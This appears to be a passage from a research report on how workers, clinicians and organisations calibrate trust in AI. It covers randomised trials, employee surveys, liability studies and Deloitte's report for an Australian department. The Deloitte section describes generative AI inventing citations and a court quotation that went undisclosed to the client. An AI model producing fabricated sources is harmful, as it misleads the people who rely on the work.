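checking time + (chance of failure × 3 hours)

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 79% of the time, delegating takes an average of 0.5 + 0.21 × 3 hours, or about 1 hour 8 minutes. If it succeeds 25% of the time, the average is 0.5 + 0.75 × 3 hours, or 2 hours 45 minutes. That is still 15 minutes less than doing the task without the agent, so a researcher could sensibly delegate work that they expect the agent to fail at. If checking took an hour and a half, delegating the second task would take 45 minutes longer than doing it without the agent. A record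 of delegated tasks doesn't show how long the checks took, or whether anybody made them.

The harm a missed failure would do matters too. A success rate of 79% is high compared with the agent's other work, but it may be far too low to leave an expensive training run unattended overnight. TechRadar reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. In OpenAI's earlier figures, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who saw only that such tasks had succeeded, and stopped supervising the next ones, would probably get worse results.

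Infobae reports that by October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Two-thirds ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Reliance on agents therefore grew much faster than success rates did, but this doesn't prove over-reliance, because researchers may run several attempts and discard most of them. Still, nobody can closely follow nearly six days of work in one day. Researchers must depend on tests, summaries or other software to decide which parts to read, so their trust in those aids matters as much as their trust in the agents.

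The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI describe different agents and users, so combining them would not measure calibration. To measure that, a company would need to record, for each kind of task, how often its own staff accept an agent's work unchanged and how often that work later turns out to be sound.

### Does reliance measure good clinical use?

Following an AI tool's advice more often does not necessarily help patients, which is the tool's purpose in a hospital. A radiologist who would have diagnosed a clot anyway appears in the log as agreeing with the AI, although the AI contributed nothing to the diagnosis. At Duke, some physicians who did not believe a sepsis alert still watched the patient more closely. The log would record this as a rejection even if the extra attention helped the patient. A physician may also reject correct advice for a good reason, for example because the patient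 refuses the treatment.

Measuring reliance can do harm if managers turn it into a target. Staff who have to justify rejecting a tool's advice, but not accepting it, can improve their figures by agreeing more often, whatever the patient needs. Hospitals could avoid this by judging the tool on missed diagnoses, unnecessary treatment, staff time and patients' health.

But these outcomes depend on much besides the AI, as the death rates in the clot study illustrate, and a hospital can't tell from them what to fix. If patients do no better after a tool arrives, the staff may have ignored good advice, which might call for training, or followed bad advice, which might call for a better tool. Records of reliance can help distinguish the two if somebody checks a sample of the cases.

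The clot study included about 5,700 flags, of which radiologists accepted roughly 4,800 and rejected 940. A panel of experts could reread all the rejected scans and a random sample of the accepted ones, without knowing the first radiologist's decision. Suppose the panel found that 80% of the rejected flags and 5% of the accepted ones were wrong. Radiologists would then have accepted about 240 of 990 wrong flags, an over-reliance rate of 24%. If instead 40% of the rejected flags and 15% of the accepted ones were wrong, the over-reliance rate would be 66%, even though the rejection rate would be the same.

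Experts would disagree about some scans, and they would also have to reread a sample of unflagged scans to find clots that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. But if they repeated the review each year, the hospital could see whether radiologists who reject fewer flags also accept more false ones.

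## Randomised trials in working organisations

Hospital records could not show whether radiologists agreed with a clot-detection tool because of its alerts or because they had seen the clot themselves. Random assignment can separate these explanations. An organisation can use it during ordinary work by randomly choosing which staff get an AI or which cases they see its output on.

Most trials inside organisations measure performance, so trust can only be inferred. This is partly because organisations want to know whether the work improves, and busy staff have little time for questionnaires. Most trials also give an AI to only one group, and researchers can't usefully ask the other group how much they trust a system they have never used. To compare trust, researchers need two groups that both use the AI, but under different conditions.

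### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

When someone calls an ambulance for a person who has collapsed, the dispatcher must judge from the conversation whether the person's heart has stopped and, if so, tell the caller how to start chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested an AI that listened to calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. It estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it.

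Across 169,049 calls, the AI detected 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the AI's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions. The main comparison covered 654 calls in which the AI had correctly flagged an arrest.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
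| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The differences in recognition and instructions are small enough to be due to chance.

Dispatchers identified 93% of the arrests when they saw the AI's correct alerts (first column) and 90.5% when the alerts were hidden from them (second column), so the 93% alone does not show that they relied heavily on the AI. At the 90.5% rate, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests without the alerts, and they missed 22 with them. The alerts therefore made a difference in roughly 8 of the 30 cases where they could have helped. With so few calls, the true share could be anywhere from none to about 70%.

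Blomberg and colleagues designed their trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers recognised so many of these cardiac arrests unaided that even perfect use of the alerts would have added only 9.5 points.

Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that following every alert would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests and to send 1,519 more full emergency responses to people whose hearts had not stopped. So when a dispatcher was not already treating a call as an arrest, an alert was right only about once in 29 times. The ambulance service might still want dispatchers to follow the alerts, because missing an arrest is much worse than sending an unneeded ambulance. But that depends on how many ambulances it can spare, which a dispatcher on the phone cannot judge.

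*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the AI gave dispatchers no explanation for its alerts. The trial therefore can't show whether explanations would have helped.

The calls were part of the dispatchers' normal work, which makes this trial more realistic than a simulation. It measured the dispatchers' actions, not their opinions of the AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, emergency services around the world have since introduced AI-assisted dispatch. The trial's technology is now old, so its detection rates are a poor guide to current systems.

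### Warnings and coaching in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, did much more to get its staff to use an AI than the Copenhagen service, which gave dispatchers a protocol for responding to alerts. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then continue without changing anything.

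An earlier version worked only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings they would have received. Penda then compared the share of visits in each group that ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate.

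At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings were acting on few of them. Penda reviewed the warnings, found most of them sound, and in March began a campaign to change how clinicians responded:

- Respected colleagues at each clinic, whom Penda called peer champions, explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others individually.
- Training sessions discussed real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red warning.
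- Clinicians learned their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. Penda praised those who did well.
- Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had already gone to collect medicine.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, also judged a sample of visits. In the first month, they found treatment errors 4% less common with the tool and diagnostic errors 6% less common. During the campaign, these reductions grew to 13% and 16%. However, the margins of error for the two periods overlap, and the tool's effect on errors in ordering tests did not grow.

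This is the best evidence so far that an organisation can change how staff respond to an AI's warnings, but it doesn't establish that coaching was the cause. Everyone randomly assigned the tool also got the coaching. During the first month, Penda had also adjusted the warnings and fixed a fault that delayed them, and clinicians had gained some practice. The steady 40% in the other group makes a change in the patients an unlikely explanation. To distinguish the effect of coaching from that of faster software, Penda would have had to give everyone the repaired tool and coach only some of them.

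The left-in-red rate also measures more than reliance. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. So part of the improvement came from clinicians who had learned to avoid triggering warnings. Their notes also grew longer, so some may have cleared a warning by writing more without treating the patient differently. The independent physicians could have missed this because, like the tool, they judged the visits from the notes.

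A lower rate is not always better. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, so in about a third of them the clinician may have been right to ignore it. They also found an error in 34% of visits that ended in green, so a green mark is a poor reason to stop checking. Physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so both figures are rough. By the end, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no visit in red. Some of them may have been following warnings they should have questioned, especially because Penda was ranking them on this measure. The rate among clinicians who left the most visits in red rose again towards the end, despite the coaching.

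OpenAI paid for the study, and Korom and colleagues include employees of both OpenAI and Penda. Of the 57 clinicians with the tool, 36 answered a survey, and all 36 said that it improved their care. This suggests that they valued the tool, but it doesn't show whether they knew when to trust it.

### The later trial at Penda

Four days after the first study ended, a partly different team, including three of the first study's authors from Penda, began a trial at 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that this time the organisation added no incentives to use the tool.

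A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings, and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since only 4% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate, most of the unjustified responses were probably under-reliance. The panel reviewed only red warnings, so it could not identify cases where clinicians relied too much on a green mark.

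The two studies measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the lack of incentives caused the low rate of full compliance. In the first study, a clinician who only partly followed the advice might still have cleared the red warning. Many of the same clinicians probably took part in both studies, so some had recently had coaching, and some in the new control group may have already learned from the tool.

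Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect. Their estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more. Clinicians with the tool did record more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment rarely failed in either group, so better decisions could not have lowered the failure rate by much.

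One Penda clinician, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), credited the tool with helping to find an infant's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Such an experience could raise a clinician's trust, as the rescue videos did for F-16 pilots, but the trial did not measure trust as an outcome. Of these trials, the two Penda studies still come closest to addressing calibration, because they took place during ordinary work and experts judged both the warnings and the clinicians' decisions.

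### New products at Procter & Gamble

Clinicians at Penda each saw their own patients, whereas *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI affects people who normally work in teams. It analysed the work of 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (776 in the 2025 working paper). In 2024, each person spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as finding an idea for a new product. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an AI built on GPT-4. Each pair had one technical and one commercial specialist.

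Expert evaluators scored the solutions without knowing who had used AI. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A gain of 0.37 would lift an average solution above roughly 64% of those by people working alone without AI. Pairs with AI did not score significantly higher than pairs without it. Everyone in the AI groups also had an hour's training in using it, so the results reflect the AI and the training together.

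The problems were real, and the best ideas went to senior managers. However, the pairs were formed only for the day, and nobody faced consequences for trusting a bad idea. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured quality, expertise and emotions rather than trust. People who used AI reported a greater rise in enthusiasm and energy, but someone can enjoy working with an AI and still doubt its answers.

Participants also wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. People using AI were thus worse at telling which idea was best, a skill they need to calibrate their reliance on it. Their chosen ideas were still better on average because the AI had improved the ideas enough to make up for the worse choices.

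The researchers also asked participants whether they expected their solution to rank in the top tenth. Orrell, in *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI*, reports that teams with AI were less confident, even though their solutions were more likely to rank that high, and reads this as unease about AI. Another possible explanation is that those with AI assumed everyone had it, and so had no reason to expect an advantage. Participants did not know that other groups were working under different conditions.

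### Delegating to an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, measured how much work people left to an AI. They recruited 2,234 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave them 40 minutes to write advertisements for a think tank's report. They randomly paired each person with another participant or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o, which could chat, edit the text and choose images. Participants were not told whether their partner was human or an AI, but 95% of those with an AI guessed correctly.

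The AI wrote 58% of the text in its teams. In teams of two people, each partner necessarily wrote 50% on average. Ju and Aral call the difference delegation, but people may not have chosen to delegate. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the AI to consider acting, so it could write without being asked. The researchers also counted any sudden addition of more than ten characters as the AI's work, so text that a person pasted in could have been credited to the AI.

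People's behaviour after praising their partner is more informative. In the minutes after someone praised the AI's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points, whereas there was no such rise after praise between people. This is consistent with people giving an AI more work after seeing it do well. But the trial did not randomise who praised the AI, and the AI may simply have been writing more at those moments.

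People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements each, with better text but worse images. Ju and Aral suggest that people trusted the AI's choice of images less, though they did not ask participants about this. They then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. This tested the advertisements in a real market, but the people who made them were strangers doing a single task, with no colleagues or clients to answer to.

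| Trial | Setting | Stakes | People around the AI | Assigned at random | Measure of reliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Real emergency calls | Life or death | Dispatcher and caller | Whether the alert appeared | Arrests recognised with alerts shown or hidden | 93.1% against 90.5%, possibly by chance |
| Penda, first study | Ordinary clinic visits | Patients' health | Clinician and patient, with coaches and managers | Access to the tool | Visits left in red | 20% against 40% after fixes and coaching |
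| Penda, later trial | Ordinary clinic visits | Patients' health | Clinician and patient | Access to the tool | Experts' review of 1,000 red warnings | Clinicians fully followed 19.5%; no clear benefit to patients |
| Procter & Gamble | One-day workshop on real problems | Recognition from senior managers | One or two professionals | AI, and a human partner | None among the main outcomes | Better solutions with AI, worse choice among ideas |
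| Advertising task | 40 minutes online | A chance of a $100 prize | One person | A human or an AI partner | Share of text written by the partner | 58% against 50% |

### Varying how people work with an AI

Trials that give an AI to only one group test the AI and people's reliance on it together. Researchers can learn more about reliance by giving everyone the AI and varying something else, such as whether its advice includes an explanation. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose how to invest a pension, and adding a written rationale to the AI's recommendation had no detectable effect on how closely they followed it. Those who started far from the recommendation mostly stayed far from it. But the participants were not making this choice as part of their jobs, and a professional who can check a rationale may make better use of it.

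*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested software that plans nurses' shifts with 16 healthcare professionals in a hospital. They were less confident in their decisions when the software displayed its uncertainty, which is an improvement only if they had been too confident before. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, 16 clinicians rated their trust in the AI at 5.18 out of 7. Using it made them more confident but not significantly more accurate. Both studies asked about attitudes that the larger trials left out, but they are too small to show how a whole hospital would respond.

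A trial could also vary who can see that a worker followed the AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), 450 freelance workers classified images, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied what a human evaluator would see, including how much each worker had relied on the AI. The AI was equally accurate for everyone, so any difference in how often workers followed it would reflect concern about the evaluator's opinion. A similar design could help test whether the trauma doctors who feared their colleagues' reaction to an override would behave differently in private.

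Companies can also vary how much an AI does on its own. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a 17-day trial in 2024 at the Chinese company Alibaba, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Of these workers, 302 were randomly assigned to supervise an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while they answered the rest themselves. The other workers answered every chat. For chats the agent could handle, the company paid workers by volume, whether the agent or a person did the work. Workers therefore had a financial reason to leave chats to the agent even if they did not trust it. A trial that also varied the pay could measure how much this incentive mattered.

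## How workers, managers and the people served see the same AI: surveys and scenario studies

The trials mostly recorded what workers did with an AI. Surveys and interviews can record what people think of it, including people who never use it, such as job applicants and patients. Even within one hospital, managers judged AI tools by overall accuracy, while radiologists had to defend each diagnosis. People outside an organisation usually see only the decision, so they have still less information for judging the AI.

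### The people behind a system and the people it judges

In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI that supports decisions, and seven people affected by such decisions. Five of the second group had applied for a job, one for a loan and one for access to a service.

Both groups thought trust in an AI depends heavily on trust in the people around it. Developers and managers stressed that clients who trust the development team may trust the system before it exists. One job applicant wanted employers to at least say that they were using AI. Another distrusted any decision made jointly by a person and a machine, because nobody had specified which had the final say. Several people in each group said certification would help, but five of the seven affected people added that it mattered who issued the certificate.

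The groups disagreed about three common ways of building trust.

| | People behind the systems | People the decisions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Some wanted to explain each recommendation, and three stressed explaining how the team works | Found explanations complex and of little use, and did not mention how the team works |
| Education | Wanted the public to understand AI in general | Wanted knowledge of the particular system that they could act on |
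| Interaction | A way to explore the AI's recommendations | A chance to challenge or negotiate the decision |

One applicant doubted that explanations would help even the employer, because anyone with time to review them would have made the decision themselves. An account of how developers prepared the data is even less useful to a rejected applicant. An employer could therefore get everything it wanted from a developer while applicants still had no reason to trust the result.

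These interviews show that such differences exist, but not how common they are. The researchers found the 14 participants partly through friends and colleagues. The affected people had not dealt with the systems that the other group built, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the systems.

### What employees report about trust and use

Many employees use AI themselves, and their managers may also use it to make decisions about them. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people, 32,352 of whom were working, online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The samples broadly matched each country's adult population by age, gender and region.

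The survey measured trust at work by asking how willing people were to rely on an AI's output or share information with it. By this measure, 53% of workers trusted AI at work. The average was 63% in emerging economies and 45% in advanced ones. Because the measure is based on willingness, it is closer to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust than to Lee and See's.

Other questions asked those who used AI how often they had done certain things at work.

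| | Rarely | Sometimes to very often | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 24% | 42% | 66% |
| Put in less effort because they could rely on AI | 21% | 51% | 72% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 25% | 31% | 56% |

According to the report's summary, two in three employees rely on AI output without evaluating it, but this figure includes the 24% who did so rarely. Unchecked reliance appears more common than trust if they are included (66% against 53%) and less common if they are excluded (42%). Neither comparison is sound, because the trust question was about willingness in general and the reliance question was about particular occasions. An employee who distrusts AI might still forward an unchecked AI summary of a meeting because a mistake in it would do no harm.

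Trust and use were moderately correlated (0.46). But once Gillespie and colleagues accounted for factors such as people's knowledge of AI and their employer's support, trust added little to predictions of how often people used AI. Higher trust did predict less critical engagement, which includes checking accuracy and considering the tool's limits. Knowledge of AI was the strongest predictor of both more use and more critical engagement. An employer that only encourages trust might therefore see little increase in use and some decline in checking. However, a single survey cannot establish causes, and people rated their own knowledge.

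Managers may not see much of this. In the survey, 57% said they had not been open about using AI, for example by avoiding mentioning it or presenting its output as their own. A manager who trusts an employee's report may therefore be trusting an AI without knowing it. Bans did not seem to stop employees from putting sensitive material into public AI tools. Two-thirds of employees whose organisation banned generative AI said they had entered company information or copyrighted material into these tools, compared with one-third of those whose organisation had no policy. Some organisations may have introduced a ban because staff were already doing this, so the difference does not show that bans increase misuse. People may also have under-reported their misuse, even in an anonymous survey.

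Employees were cautious about AI that helps managers decide on hiring, promotion and pay. The most popular arrangement, chosen by 45%, gave people 75% of the control and AI 25%. Only 12% wanted AI to have more control than people.

In the 17 countries that a similar survey had covered in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, while the average trust score had fallen from 4.5 to 4.3. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had encountered AI's errors and adjusted their trust accordingly. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure how accurate the AI was at their work. If the tools improved between 2022 and 2024, the lower trust could have been less justified than the earlier, higher trust.

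A survey of attitudes cannot show by itself whether people's trust in AI is deserved. Two employees might both say they are mostly willing to rely on AI, but one uses it to shorten emails, which it does well, and the other to calculate tax in a country whose rules it often gets wrong. They would get the same trust score, although only the first employee's trust is deserved. To detect the difference, someone would have to check a sample of the output each employee accepted.

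### Workslop and trust in the sender

Employees who receive a colleague's work often have to guess how much of it came from an AI and whether anyone checked it. In August and September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", low-quality AI-generated work that people pass on to colleagues.

Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (2026) reports that 41% of respondents could recall a specific case of workslop, or poor-quality AI-generated work, that had affected their own work. About half of those who received workslop thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable, and 42% thought the sender less trustworthy. Fortune (2025) reports that a third told teammates about it, so one careless document can also damage the sender's reputation among people who never saw it.

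More than half of respondents admitted to sending workslop. One in ten said at least half of the AI-generated work they sent was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. Many of the people disappointed by the workslop they receive must therefore also send it.

These figures do not show how much of the lost trust is due to AI. Colleagues would probably think less of someone who sent a careless report written by hand. The survey covered bad experiences, and recipients may not notice when AI contributed to good work. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells services meant to help companies get more from AI.

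Fortune reports the study's estimate of the cost of workslop as $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 41% who received workslop, because $186 a month for all 10,000 employees would come to about $22 million a year.

### What workers expect of colleagues and of AI

A more recent survey, *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, covers only Microsoft. Of the 20,000 employees invited, 1,534 gave usable answers in July and August 2026. About 70% of these respondents used AI several times a day, so the results are a poor guide to workplaces where AI is still unusual.

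Survey respondents described in their own words what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the 991 people whose answers the researchers could classify, 64% said the sender should read and verify the work before sending it, and 22% said the sender should understand it well enough to explain it and answer for it. One respondent described a colleague who used AI to summarise the respondent's own document and then asked them whether the summary was correct. Another objected to a colleague who used an AI's analysis to argue with them about a legal question in the respondent's own area of expertise.

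Only 12% of respondents said that senders should disclose their use of AI. Because people answered in their own words, the others may not have thought of it, but 5% rejected special disclosure or thought that failing to use AI was the greater fault. Some respondents thought senders should check AI-generated documents even if they disclosed the use of AI, and resented being asked to verify the documents themselves because that passed the sender's job to the reader.

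Employees may have reason to hide their use of AI. The study cites earlier experiments in which people who disclosed it were trusted less or seemed less competent. When colleagues don't disclose it, recipients look for clues. In the Microsoft survey, 76 people treated stock phrases or formatting as signs that nobody had reviewed the work. These clues are unreliable, because a careful writer may use the same phrases and a polished document may contain errors nobody checked for. Recipients can therefore trust the wrong colleagues as well as the wrong documents. One respondent said that trust in a colleague who sends unreviewed work is hard to repair, and that they would be wary of anything the colleague sent later.

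In the same survey, 732 people rated the importance of various qualities in a human colleague, and 802 others rated the same qualities in an AI, using identical wording. Of the 75 qualities, 18 were rated clearly more important in a person and 19 in an AI.

Respondents wanted an AI to have relevant expertise from the start, but they accepted that a person would learn over time. They also cared more about seeing sources and uncertainty from an AI than from a person, mostly so that they could catch the AI's errors. They wanted people to take responsibility for the result. In 59% of their explanations for how they rated AI on this and related qualities, respondents said that accountability had to stay with humans. They could therefore trust an AI less than an equally accurate colleague, because the AI cannot be held accountable for a mistake.

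These are stated preferences, and the same people may behave differently when a deadline is close. The two surveys together suggest this, since most of the Microsoft respondents who described good practice wanted colleagues to verify AI output, but two-thirds of the AI users in the global survey had at some point relied on it without verifying it.

### Professionals who work with an AI

Patients can rarely tell whether a technician has done a scan properly, though a colleague can often spot a bad report. In the course-planning experiment by Kim and colleagues, mistakes lowered trust in the adviser but did not raise trust in the AI. Whether the AI checked automatically or at the adviser's request made no detectable difference.

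Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then tested a medical version. They asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg while watching a video of a technician who made either two errors or none. At two points, the technician compared the scan with a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or received an automatic check from the AI. The AI was always right, and every scan ended successfully.

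In a combined analysis of both experiments (323 participants), errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert, including competence, integrity and willingness to use the expert again. Errors did not detectably change trust in the AI or trust in the expert and AI as a pair. In the course-planning experiment alone, errors lowered two of the three ratings of the pair, but the difference between the experiments could be due to chance.

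The results do not show that people unfairly denied the AI credit. In the medical version, the AI was right whether it caught an error or confirmed good work, so participants had only modest reason to trust it more in one case than in the other. Lower trust in the technician was also reasonable, because the errors were real. But the technician and the AI together produced a good scan every time, so a patient who avoided them because of the technician's errors would be giving up a process that worked.

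Errors did not detectably harm trust more in medicine than in course planning, but how the AI was involved mattered more in medicine. The table shows how participants rated the expert's competence on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | Expert asks the AI | AI checks automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course planning | 5.87 | 5.67 | 5.73 |
| Ultrasound scan | 4.61 | 4.99 | 5.71 |

The differences in the first row could be due to chance. In the second row, automatic checks led to clearly higher ratings than either alternative. Asking the AI did not make the technician seem less competent than using the book. In optional comments, some participants saw asking the AI as a sign of inexperience, while others saw it as careful.

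The higher stakes of medicine may not explain this result. The experiments also differed in the expert's job and in format, with one using chat messages and the other a video. The technician without AI consulted a book during the scan even when there was no error, which may have looked like inexperience and lowered the first rating. Researchers could isolate the effect of stakes by keeping the video the same and varying only what participants believe would follow from a bad scan.

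Participants, who came from the website Prolific and received $4.50 for about 15 minutes, only imagined having a blood clot or a degree at risk, and they had not known the expert for years. A frightened patient might react more strongly to an error, while one who had long had good experiences with the technician might forgive it.

Kim and colleagues suggest that clinics could present AI checks as routine. They add that in some settings it may be enough to tell patients that an AI is involved, without showing whether the technician asked for its help. This could protect a careful technician from seeming unsure. It could also keep patients from noticing that a technician needs help with every scan, so that they trust that person more than their work warrants.

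## Who answers for errors: cases, liability studies and rules

The Microsoft employees wanted a person to stay accountable for work that an AI had helped produce. That person has to consider whether the AI's advice is good and how the decision would look to a manager, client or court if it turned out badly. Fear of blame can therefore lead someone to reject good advice or follow bad advice.

### How fear of blame affects one decision

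Suppose a physician is choosing between two doses of a chemotherapy drug for a patient with ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends one of them. The better dose carries a 5% risk of serious harm, and the worse dose 10%. But if the patient is harmed, the physician expects a 70% chance of being held liable in court after the better dose and a 30% chance after the worse one.

| | Risk of harm | Risk of liability if harm occurs | Overall risk of liability |
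|---|---|---|---|
| Better dose | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| Worse dose | 10% | 30% | 3% |

A physician who wanted only to avoid liability would give the worse dose, which doubles the patient's risk of harm.

Expectations about liability can lead a physician to the wrong decision even when they judge the AI correctly. A physician may override an AI that recommends a better but unusual dose because they expect a court to favour standard practice. They may also follow an AI that recommends a worse dose because they expect a court to ask why they ignored it.

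*Explainability matters* (2025) describes following the machine as the safer option from a purely legal point of view. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how liability can lead physicians to use AI too little or too much. At intermediate levels of liability, fear of lawsuits leads the physician to use the AI too little. At high levels, the company that makes the AI invests more in its accuracy, and the physician uses it too much. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet observed the pattern in hospitals.

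Physicians think about liability when they consider using AI. All ten interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that physicians might rely on an AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. One was concerned about the legal effect of having to document whether they had accepted or rejected its advice. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), which probably draws on the same interviews, physicians wanted the AI to show guidelines from medical societies and hospitals beside its recommendation. A physician could then cite the guidelines when overriding an AI that departs from them, but following the AI would be harder to defend even when the departure was justified.

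### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. Elish argues that blame can fall on a person who had only limited control over what the system did. According to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

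Liability can fall on the physician or hospital without anyone intending it. *Explainability matters* points out that a patient harmed by a faulty AI may struggle to prove that it was defective or that the defect caused the injury. Suing the physician or hospital may be easier.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes people who are blamed for an AI's error that they had little power to prevent. At Urbanside, lung radiologists had ways to check the AI's results, but bone-age radiologists had almost none. The term would therefore fit a bone-age radiologist blamed for accepting a wrong estimate better than a lung radiologist blamed for a similar mistake.

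*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested whom people blame when the law does not let them blame the AI. In the experiment, 199 US participants acted as jurors in invented cases where generative AI contributed to unintended harm, such as a loss of data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the organisation that deployed it and the AI itself. They then divided it again after the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault.

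Only one-third of participants had given the AI any of the blame, and that blame often moved to the user and the victim. The shift to the user fits Elish's argument, but the shift to the victim goes beyond it and can cost the victim money. Where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $10,000 less if ten percentage points of blame moved to them. However, the researchers' instructions forced participants to reassign the AI's share.

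### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A dispute between the consulting firm Deloitte and an Australian government department shows how responsibility for errors was assigned in practice. In December 2024, the department hired Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published the report in July 2025.

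Emails and letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that on 22 August a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns about the report's references. Deloitte had cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that did not exist, one of them on five different pages. It had also given the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and, according to the journalist, cited it for a point about system design when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Newsday (2025) reports that the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

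Deloitte had used generative AI to analyse computer code, which the department had agreed to after considering a business case. Deloitte also used it to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and later confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. According to the department, the firm acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

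Neither Deloitte's checks nor the department's stopped the invented references before publication. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media. The department had relied on the report for independent assurance. The report's quality also mattered to jobseekers, because the system it reviewed could affect their income.

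The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's original value, and a spokesperson later confirmed the refund. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the report. The firm corrected the references and the court summary, and added a description of the agreed use of AI for the code. In its letter to the department, it did not list a similar description of the use of AI on citations. Deloitte maintained that none of the changes affected its findings or recommendations.

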